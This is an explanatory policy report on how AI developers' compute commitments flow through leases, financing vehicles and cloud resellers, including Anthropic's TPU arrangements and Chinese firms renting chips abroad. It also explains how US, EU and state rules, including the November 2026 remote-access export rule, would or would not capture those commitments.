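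Finally, some companies run or train models on a customer's behalf. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers who use it there pay for the model's output without renting chips. Recording every such customer as a holder of compute would make little sense. But if a developer hires a contractor to train a model to its specifications, the chips are used for the developer's work, and a record that listed only the contractor would omit the company that ends up with the model.

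### How Google's chips reach Anthropic

The best-documented chain supplies Anthropic with Google's TPUs. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough to buy the chips itself. Google and Broadcom did not want to keep the chips on their balance sheets. A special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction, therefore buys the chips with borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic.

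Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the deal works. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed to lend the vehicle $34.5 billion. The vehicle uses the money to buy racks, which are cabinets of connected servers, totaling more than one gigawatt of capacity. The Decoder puts the number of chips at roughly a million TPUs. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

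The lenders pay in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid around $24 billion by summer 2027. Their payment schedule is therefore a better guide than the $34.5 billion total to when Anthropic will get its chips.

Broadcom's guarantee covers $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and must then pay what the protected lenders are still owed, up to the $29 billion limit. According to its quarterly report, Broadcom expects its exposure to rise as racks are installed and fall as the customer pays. Regular updates on that exposure would give outsiders some evidence of rack deliveries, but the report gives only the maximum exposure.

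Apollo (2026), a joint press release with Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone, announced that the racks would go into sites run by Fluidstack, starting in mid-2026. Epoch AI identifies five such sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power and about $15.2 billion of debt of their own. A separate project company owns each building and leases it to Fluidstack, which leases the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to protect the buildings' lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

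TeraWulf is the landlord at one of these sites, Lake Mariner in New York State. Fluidstack's building lease there runs for ten years, with options to extend, so it will outlast any five-year chip lease that starts at the same time.

The table shows which company's documents contain each link.

| Link | Where it appears | Is Anthropic named? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gets TPU capacity through Broadcom | Broadcom's report to the SEC of 6 April 2026 | Yes |
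| An investor takes over the purchase and lease agreements | Broadcom's quarterly report to 3 May 2026 | No, only "a customer" |
| Broadcom guarantees the lease payments | The same quarterly report | No, only "a customer" |
| Apollo and Blackstone finance the racks | Joint press release of 9 June 2026 | Yes |
| Google sells TPU hardware | Google's total cloud backlog | No |
| Anthropic leases the racks | Anthropic's S-1, which lists the leases under Broadcom | It is Anthropic's own filing |
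| TeraWulf leases Lake Mariner to Fluidstack | TeraWulf's announcement of August 2025 | No |

TeraWulf's August 2025 announcement mentioned Fluidstack and Google's support, but readers could not have known which developer would use the site. Three months later, Anthropic announced its $50 billion data-centre plan with Fluidstack. TeraWulf did name Anthropic in the filing on its Kentucky lease, because Anthropic is the tenant there.

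The documents are hard to match even for a reader who has them all. Broadcom states in its quarterly report that on 8 June it arranged for "an investor partner" to take on existing purchase and lease agreements. An official who had recorded Broadcom as the lessor in May would have had the wrong company a month later. Tom's Hardware still found the leases listed under Broadcom in the October S-1. Epoch AI calls the vehicle both AI XPV Platform and AI Hardware XPV, while The Decoder calls it Compute SPV.

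It is also unclear who sells the racks to the vehicle. Cape Fear Advisors says the vehicle pays Google, whereas The Decoder says Broadcom resells Google's chips. If Google is the seller, its $462.3 billion cloud backlog may have included chips that Anthropic reports as leases from Broadcom, because Google's finance chief has said the backlog includes agreements to sell TPU hardware.

Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) covers about 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic will start to receive in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors connects that report to the June vehicle, but the June vehicle's racks were due from mid-2026. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes a later vehicle that fits the 3.5 gigawatts better, with deliveries from 2027. That vehicle will borrow $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

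Broadcom's guarantee works differently in the second deal. According to UA.News, if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion.

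The two vehicles together have about $98 billion of financing, while Anthropic's filing lists about $161.2 billion of rent on Broadcom equipment. Some of the difference may be the lessors' profit. The rest may be for racks that no vehicle has yet financed, in which case more lessors will probably appear.

### When one cloud rents from another

Microsoft has rented chips from CoreWeave, reportedly to serve OpenAI. CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to spend potentially billions of dollars with CoreWeave over several years, partly to make sure OpenAI had enough computing power. CoreWeave's accounts confirm only that Microsoft was its largest customer, so the link to OpenAI comes only from CNBC's unnamed source.

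OpenAI later began buying from CoreWeave directly, under contracts worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. Reuters reported in June 2025 that CoreWeave would also supply capacity to Google's cloud, which would sell it to OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore be using CoreWeave's chips through three routes, only one of which involves a contract between the two companies. An official who searched CoreWeave's customer list for OpenAI would find the direct contracts and could easily mistake them for all the capacity OpenAI gets from CoreWeave.

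### Counting the same compute twice

Suppose a developer commits to buy $10 billion of compute from cloud A. Cloud A does not have enough chips, so it commits to buy $6 billion of that compute from cloud B. A's backlog rises by $10 billion and B's by $6 billion. Both companies have followed the accounting rules, because each has a contract with a customer. An official who adds the two backlogs gets $16 billion, although the developer has committed to buy only $10 billion of compute.

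The correction is to count compute at the end user, the party whose work the chips perform, and subtract whatever a provider bought for resale:

End users' commitments = sum of providers' backlogs − purchases for resale included in those backlogs

In the example, this is $10 billion + $6 billion − $6 billion = $10 billion. The table applies the rule to variations in which the developer's contract with A is still worth $10 billion.

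| Situation | Sum of backlogs | Subtract | End users' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resells everything it buys from B | $16 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| A resells $4 billion of it and uses $2 billion for its own models | $16 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| A resells everything, and B obtains $2 billion of its capacity from cloud C | $18 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| A resells everything, but B leaves the contract out of its backlog because it lasts under a year | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |

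The second row matters for companies like Microsoft, which rents chips for its own use as well as for customers. Subtracting everything Microsoft rents would leave out the compute it uses itself. In the last row, if the short contract was never in the sum, subtracting it would wrongly reduce the developer's calculated commitment to $4 billion.

A provider may also rent capacity before it has found a customer. If A had resold only $4 billion of B's capacity, the remaining $2 billion would have no end user yet. An official could record it as unassigned and update the entry once A sold it.

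Outsiders cannot apply the correction precisely, because providers don't publish how much they buy for resale, but they can limit the error. In June 2026, Microsoft had $678 billion of remaining performance obligations and CoreWeave had a backlog of about $104 billion, for a total of $782 billion. Any double counting between them comes from Microsoft's contracts with CoreWeave, so it cannot exceed $104 billion, and the corrected total must be between $678 billion and $782 billion. The uncertainty is much larger for OpenAI alone, since the overlap might be a big part of its compute or almost none of it.

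Subtracting dollars also gives the wrong number of chips when the reseller adds a markup. Suppose B charges A $20,000 per chip per year and A charges the developer $25,000. A's $6 billion buys 300,000 chip-years from B, for which the developer pays A $7.5 billion. The developer's remaining $2.5 billion buys 100,000 chip-years on A's own machines, for a total of 400,000. An official who subtracted A's $6 billion from the developer's $10 billion would treat the other $4 billion as payment for A's own machines. That would give 160,000 chip-years there and 460,000 overall, which is 15% too high. Counting chips from the start avoids this error.

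Leased compute can also be counted more than once. Anthropic's first vehicle owns more than a gigawatt of racks. These go inside the Fluidstack sites, which have 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Adding the two figures gives more than 2.4 gigawatts, but the sites can run only 1.43 gigawatts of chips. The vehicle's debt, Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's guarantee also all relate to the same racks, so adding them would count the racks three times.

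The contracts further up the chain are still worth keeping, though they should not add to the developer's total. B's contract may be the only document that shows where the chips are, and an official can use it to check A's claim about its capacity.

### Chinese companies and chips in other countries

The identity of the end user also matters for export controls. Since 2023, companies have generally needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to any business headquartered in China, even for delivery outside China. But when the deals described here were made, a company in Indonesia or Japan could buy the chips and lawfully rent a Chinese developer access to them, as long as it did not know that the developer would use them for purposes such as weapons or military intelligence.

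The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, for around $100 million. The seller was Aivres, a US server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. By the Journal's account, INF Tech, an AI company based in Shanghai, was already lined up as the customer when Indosat bought the servers, so Indosat knew from the start who the end user would be.

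Lawyers the Journal consulted considered the arrangement legal. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with US export rules, and the Journal did not show otherwise. The arrangement still involved significant compute. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, INF Tech would have the equivalent of about 5,800 H100s, which could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in roughly seven weeks at 40% utilisation.

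The Financial Times reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the deals, that the Chinese technology company Tencent had secured access through a third party to much of Datasection's supply of about 15,000 Blackwell chips. Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that rents out AI chips, had told investors about large contracts without naming Tencent. If the report was correct, investors knew that the compute had been sold but not who would use it. Renting the chips to Tencent was lawful for the same reason as the Jakarta deal.

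The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, is much less settled. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Its data centres in Southeast Asia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which could be lawful.

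The more serious allegation was that some chips might have gone to China itself, which would have required a US licence. Nvidia said it had looked into this and found no evidence. Neither government had announced charges when the New York Times published its report. The purchases and the investigations are therefore much better established than the alleged diversion, and Megaspeed is weaker evidence than INF Tech about how Chinese developers obtain compute.

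### Why suppliers lose sight of the end user

Cloud contracts usually contain confidentiality clauses, which can prevent a provider from telling its own suppliers who its customers are. Resellers also have a commercial reason not to name the developer, because a supplier that knows who the developer is can offer to sell to it directly. OpenAI's own contracts with CoreWeave show that a developer may be willing to buy directly.

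Broadcom named Anthropic in the June press release but not in the quarterly report, so confidentiality does not explain every missing name. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the accounting rules would have allowed Broadcom to use the name in the report, and that its reason for leaving it out is not public. Companies may omit names out of habit.

Records can also be harder to obtain when a chain of contracts crosses borders. Nvidia supplied Aivres, which sold servers to Indosat, which rented them to INF Tech. US officials could demand records from Nvidia and Aivres fairly easily, but Indosat's contract with INF Tech was between an Indonesian company and a Chinese one. A company may also operate in a different country from its parent. Indosat's controlling shareholders, for example, are from Qatar and Hong Kong. A record that gave only the customer's address or only the data centre's owner would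 miss this.

A supplier that wants to know who the end user is may have no right to find out, because a contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. If cloud B rents chips to cloud A, B has a right to ask A about its customers only if their contract grants one. A's contract with the developer must also allow A to answer. If another reseller stands between A and the developer, that reseller's contracts need the same terms. One missing clause in any of these contracts can stop the information from reaching B.

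B could insist on such clauses before it signs, but A might then rent from a competitor that asks fewer questions. A legal duty on all providers would remove B's disadvantage, at least in the countries where it applied. The United States proposed duties for foreign resellers in a 2024 draft rule, and its remote-access rule of November 2026 requires some companies to look beyond their direct customers.

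## What governments have asked companies to report

The duties that the United States drafted for foreign resellers in 2024 were part of a wider attempt to collect information from companies that use and supply compute. The attempt began with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Commerce Department followed with two proposed rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither proposed rule appears to have been finalized. The EU and several US states have passed AI laws, but these mostly concern models and the compute used to train them.

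| Instrument | Who reports | What triggers a report | Does rented compute count? | Do future contracts count? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers of very large models and holders of very large clusters | Training or planning to train such a model; acquiring, developing or possessing such a cluster | Yes for training, unclear for clusters | Only through plans | No, revoked in January 2025 |
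| Proposed rule of January 2024 | US cloud providers | A foreign customer's account or large training run | Yes | Only if the deal could lead to a large training run | No, apparently never finalized |
| Proposed rule of September 2024 | US developers and holders of clusters | The order's triggers, with some changes | Yes for training, unclear for clusters | Only through plans for the next six months | No, apparently never finalized |
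| Federal Trade Commission orders (2024) | Five named companies | An order from the commission | Yes | Yes, in three partnerships | The study is over, but the power remains |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Offering a model in the EU; reaching or expecting to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Yes, as training compute | No | Yes |
| California's frontier law | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publishing a model, a safety incident and other events | Only towards the threshold | No | Yes |
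| New York's frontier law | Much the same developers | Similar events | Only towards the threshold | No | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The 2023 executive order

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of reports. Companies developing very capable models, or showing that they intended to, had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

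The order set thresholds for the department to use until it chose its own. They covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. They also covered clusters that occupied a single data centre, had fast links between their machines and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or 50,000 at their 8-bit peak.

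The government did collect some of this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether US industry can support national defence. The act generally keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company described its cloud contracts.

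The order required developers to report their training whether they owned or rented the chips. But it covered plans to train models, and a supply contract is weak evidence of such a plan. A developer that had signed a contract for chips due in 2027 but had not decided what to train on them could reasonably have concluded that it had no training to report.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note on export controls by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the order as "now-repealed".

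### Foreign customers of US clouds

The January 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rent American servers. It covered any cloud service on which customers run their own software, from a free trial to a hall of servers dedicated to one customer. US resellers had the same duties as the cloud providers they bought from, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers did not.

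Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme, collecting every customer's name, address, contact details, internet addresses and source of payment, and using them to work out which customers were foreign. It would then have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its beneficial owners, meaning people who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. The provider would have had to keep these records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

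A US provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar programme. The provider had to list its foreign resellers for the department and hand over a reseller's written programme within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. These rules would have given providers a reason to insist on contract clauses that resale chains often lack, and the leverage to get them. However, the department described a foreign reseller as one with an account at a US provider, so a second reseller that bought from the first might have had no programme of its own.

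The part closest to a record of compute commitments concerned training runs. A provider had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The report was due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. It had to include:

- the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner
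- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- the model of chip
- how the customer protected its model weights, and any serious security incidents in the past four years.

The proposal gave no number for "large". The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately.

Under the proposal, signing a contract could trigger a report before any computing began. In its first example, a foreign company agrees to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines, and the agreement itself is reportable. In another, a US company invests in a foreign developer, partly with credits for its own cloud. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a qualifying model. Such credits are close to the reverse of a compute commitment, since the provider commits to supplying compute and the developer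 gives up shares instead of cash.

A contract for general capacity would have been a harder case. Suppose a foreign developer rents 100,000 chips for three years and gives no purpose. The provider would have had to report if it knew of a covered transaction, and "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so it could not have avoided the duty just by not asking. But it could have argued that the developer might use the chips only to serve customers. Of two providers with identical contracts, one might have reported to the department and the other might not have.

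If a US company trained a model for a foreign customer on machines in somebody else's data centre, the proposal required the company that did the training to report, not the data centre's owner.

The proposal would still have left out the largest compute commitments, because the customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. It also would not have covered INF Tech's use of Indosat's chips in Jakarta, because no US cloud service was involved.

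### Objections to the cloud proposal

Agencies usually answer public comments when they publish a final rule. Neither 2024 proposal seems to have got that far, so the comments on them received no such formal reply. In the January proposal, the department replied to 21 earlier comments on an advance notice from September 2021. Those comments were about identity checks and the department's power to restrict accounts. They predate the 2023 order, so none addressed the reports on AI training.

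Most commenters in 2021 expected substantial costs. The department responded by letting each provider design a programme to suit its own risks and dropping the idea of verifying national identity numbers. It also offered exemptions to providers with good programmes against abuse, though exempt providers would still have had to report training runs. It estimated the total cost at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate covers 25 providers, and the high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States.

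Even the high estimate may be too low for the biggest clouds. It is based on each company opening 1,000 new foreign accounts a year and spending about 20 minutes, or $39, checking each one. A hyperscaler that opened 100,000 would spend $3.9 million on these checks alone, a trivial part of its revenue. The reports on resellers and training runs together make up only about 9% of the total cost at either end of the range, so a rule that covered only large training runs would have been far cheaper than one that required checks on every foreign customer.

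Some commenters were concerned that the proposal might conflict with privacy law, particularly in the EU and California. The department replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with national and international obligations. It said that either the law did not protect the information or an exemption applied, but it did not analyze any specific conflict.

The objection about losing foreign customers concerned the department's proposed power to ban or restrict accounts from particular countries or people, which commenters warned might push customers to foreign clouds. The department said it would weigh the competitive harm to US providers before using the power. Each restriction would lapse after a year unless the department renewed it, and providers would have at least 180 days to prepare. These safeguards would not have stopped customers from leaving because they disliked the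 reporting itself. A foreign developer might well prefer a provider that did not have to tell the US government about its security failures, if it could find enough chips elsewhere.

Other commenters thought that identity checks would fail because skilled attackers can avoid them. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, made a related criticism of the January proposal in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (April 2024). It supported the goal but argued that flaws in the proposed methods would make them ineffective. This criticism is more convincing for small accounts than for large training runs. An attacker can rent one server with a false name and a stolen credit card, but a customer that wants tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract and pay very large bills. Such a customer could still hide behind a front company, so it matters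 who the beneficial owner is.

### Quarterly reports from developers and cluster holders

The September 2024 proposal would have turned the one-off survey into a regular reporting requirement. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. They would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or acquired, developed or come into possession of a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. For clusters, the bureau kept the order's threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, raised the link-speed threshold to more than 300 gigabits per second, and no longer stated that the machines had to be in one data centre.

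Contract length did not affect whether a developer had to report a training run. Birch, the invented developer that rents 100,000 H100s for 11 months at a time, could pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. It would have to report that run, as would Alder with its three-year contract. Cedar, which has 40 contracts for 2,500 chips each, might have no single cluster large enough to report, but it would still have to report a large enough training run.

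After each notification, the bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover training plans, model weights, safety tests and other security matters. The bureau could also have asked for supply contracts, but the proposal did not require it to. In each of the seven quarters after a company reported, it would have to confirm if it had nothing new to report.

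The bureau expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

The proposal would have given the bureau much less warning than contracts can. Companies would have reported each quarter on the next six months, so a new cluster would first have appeared in a report three to six months before the company expected to get it. Anthropic says it buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the bureau would have learned about a typical purchase six to 15 months after Anthropic signed the contract.

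A quick deal might have been reported only after the chips were in use. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take over Colossus 1, which is well above the cluster threshold. If the companies had made their plan after the April notification date, the next notification date would have been 15 July, about two months after Anthropic's payments began. Even then, Anthropic would have had to report the cluster only if renting it counted as possession.

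### Who possesses a rented cluster

The proposal does not define possession. Law firms differed in how they described who would have to report. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024) refers to "developers and owners" of powerful models and clusters, while Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) refers to AI developers and "computing providers". Both phrases come from brief introductions, so they are weak evidence of how the bureau would have applied the rule. Neither phrase makes clear whether a developer that rents a whole cluster would have to report it.

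The wording somewhat supports the view that the duty covers rented clusters. It applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. A company that buys a cluster has already acquired it, so "coming into possession" presumably covers something more, and in ordinary legal usage a tenant possesses a house that the landlord owns. The bureau also said it wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary" to develop advanced models, which describes a developer with exclusive use of 100,000 rented chips quite well.

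Possession could instead mean physical custody. A data-centre operator may look after machines that somebody else owns, and a cloud customer may never enter the building. Who possesses a cluster might also depend on the contract, because a developer that leases specific chips has a much stronger claim to possess it than one that buys computing from a shared fleet.

For Anthropic's leased TPUs, the financing vehicle acquires the racks, Fluidstack might have custody of them, and Anthropic controls the work that runs on them. Under the rule, all three could have reported the same cluster, or none might have reported it if each thought the duty belonged to another.

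If only owners had to report clusters, cluster reports would have been a poor guide to what developers could do. Anthropic, which rents almost all of its chips, might have reported its large training runs but no clusters. Some clusters with foreign owners might also have gone unreported. If a British company rented a cluster in Norway to a US developer, the rule might not have covered the British company, and the developer would have had to report the cluster only if it possessed it.

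If both owners and renters had to report, the bureau would have received two reports on some clusters. It could have matched them by location, which the executive order required companies to provide, and each match would have identified a cluster's owner and its user. A final rule could have settled whether renters had to report by stating that exclusive use for more than a set period counts as possession.

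### What became of the two proposals

Neither the January nor the September proposal seems to have become a final rule. The September proposal was open for comment until 11 October 2024, less than four months before the change of administration. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, lists it as not finalized in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry based on a copy from November 2024. AGORA's entry on the January proposal, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, after the revocation.

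Parts of the proposed rules still had a legal basis after Biden's order was revoked. The identity checks for US providers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office. The duties concerning foreign resellers and training runs came from Biden's order and lost their legal basis when it was revoked. For the quarterly reports, the bureau also cited powers under the Defense Production Act that an earlier order had delegated to the Commerce Department. A later administration might therefore be able to send out another survey under those powers, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

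### The contracts that the Federal Trade Commission obtained

One US agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), did examine agreements between AI developers and cloud providers. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, and it can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The companies supplied non-public information until September, and FTC staff published the results in January 2025 in a report titled *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

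The staff found that the partnerships required developers to spend much of the cloud company's investment on that company's services, which the staff called circular spending. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on the company's cloud, most of the money comes back as revenue, and the cloud company has less to lose if the developer fails.

The partnerships also gave developers varying discounts on compute, so an official who divided one of these commitments by the market price of a chip would underestimate how much compute it covered. The cloud partners could learn about the developers' future infrastructure needs, so a provider may know more about a developer's plans than an official could infer from the minimum payment in their contract.

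To protect trade secrets and confidential business information, the staff combined or anonymized some of the companies' information. Their summary of the findings omits the amounts and end dates of the spending commitments and doesn't identify which developer agreed to which terms. They also caution that a given term may not apply to every partnership. Readers cannot tell whether "a large portion" means 60% or 95%, although the FTC presumably can.

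The findings also soon became outdated. The report puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion, based on public announcements. Even if Anthropic had promised to spend all of that with Amazon, its current minimum commitment of $110.0 billion is almost 14 times as much. OpenAI's October 2025 commitment to Azure was about 18 times the $13.75 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

The FTC might not need a new law to keep such information current. The statute allows it to require "annual or special" reports about a company's business and its relations with other companies, so it could in principle order the largest developers and providers to submit their compute commitments every year. But this power is meant for studying markets, and a future commission might have little interest in collecting data for AI safety.

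### The EU and the US states

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used to train the model, the training time and the energy consumed, and must give it to the authorities on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. They cover training on both rented and owned chips, but do not require developers to list their suppliers or the compute they have ordered for later.

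The act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to the act's introductory text, developers can know this before they finish training because they have to allocate compute in advance. But the requirement applies to particular models, so a developer could contract for a million chips and not have to notify the Commission until it had decided to train a large enough model.

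California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require developers to disclose their compute contracts.

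An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have come closer by requiring operators of large clusters to identify any customer that wanted enough compute to train a very large model, and to assess whether the customer planned to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the legislature left this requirement out of SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and also focuses on safety plans and incidents. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which KPMG's *Regulatory Recap* (2026) lists as signed into law. The act's title suggests the same focus, but it is weak evidence of what developers must report about their compute.

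## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips could often rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has tried to restrict this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. An agency can bring an interim final rule into force before considering public comments.

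The rule is meant to limit access to compute, and it contains few reporting duties. But to comply, suppliers must find out who will use their chips and how much compute those users will get, which is much of what a government would want to know about compute commitments.

### When a supplier needs a licence

The rule applies to companies that export chips from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) goes through the licence test element by element. A supplier needs a licence if four conditions hold:

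- It is supplying advanced AI chips that US export controls already cover, or related servers, software or technology.
- These are going to a data centre outside the United States.
- The supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, compute to or for companies from restricted countries.
- The compute exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP.

A company comes from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as coming from a restricted country, but a US company's Beijing office does not.

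Suppose a supplier is about to ship servers to a data centre in Japan that has agreed to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai. The supplier needs a licence if it knows about the agreement or is aware that one is highly probable. The agreement counts even if the rental has not started, because the test includes compute that the data centre "will provide".

The bureau will decide applications case by case. Direct sales to companies from restricted countries mostly face a presumption of denial, according to Katten, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get approval to rent chips than to buy them.

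If the Japanese data centre signs the Shanghai customer a year after the chips arrive, the change in use still needs a licence, because the bureau treats it as a new transfer within Japan. The owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must apply. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this duty also covers operators that had no part in importing the chips, and US companies that run data centres abroad. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipients about this duty in writing.

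Data centres that were already providing this much compute to companies from restricted countries have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027.

### How much compute the threshold covers

The bureau does not translate 12 million TPP into numbers of chips, but National Law Review does so from the manufacturers' performance figures.

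| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is very little compute by the standards of the largest developers. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take about a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, they would draw about 1.1 megawatts of IT power, whereas the bureau's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. If the 2,300 Blackwell chips that Indosat bought with INF Tech as its intended customer are B200s, they would total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

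The new threshold is also less than half of the small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for a group of allies and for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the small-order exception allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

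The allowance and the new threshold limit different things, however. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer accumulate 3,400 H100s over two years without a licence. The new threshold of 12 million TPP caps the compute a data centre can provide to companies from restricted countries at any one time, and it does not grow from year to year.

The Diffusion Rule might also have given the government a better overview of the largest clouds. Under one of its authorizations, a company could have built data centres around the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. To enforce that limit, the bureau would have needed figures for the company's chips worldwide, which it does not ask for in the new rule.

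It is less clear whose compute counts towards the 12 million TPP. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, but each has only 1.6 million. WilmerHale describes adding up the access that all companies from restricted countries receive, which would put the data centre above the threshold. Katten advises data centre operators to track compute "per customer group", which would keep each start-up well below it. To be safe, an operator would have to use the combined figure.

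### Why a weekend can count and three years may not

The licence test has no minimum contract length. TPP measures how fast chips can work and does not depend on how long a customer has them. A data centre that rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company for one weekend would provide 12.7 million TPP and exceed the threshold. If it rented out 700 H100s for three years, it would provide 11.1 million TPP and stay below the threshold, although the customer could do almost 500 times as much computation.

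The law firms mention no exemption for brief access, so the weekend rental most likely counts. A developer like Birch therefore could not avoid the rule by signing 11-month contracts, as it could avoid several accounting disclosures. However, a data-centre operator has to monitor its total continuously under this approach. If it rents by the hour, it might cross the threshold when an existing customer asks for another 50 chips.

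The bureau also refers to "access", which suggests that capacity counts even when it sits idle. If a contract entitles a Chinese company to 1,000 H100s and the company normally runs 400, the data centre would probably have to count all 1,000. That figure is closer to available compute than to used compute, and a data centre can read it from its contracts without monitoring its customers' work. A capacity test suits export controls because the bureau wants to stop certain companies from getting large clusters at all.

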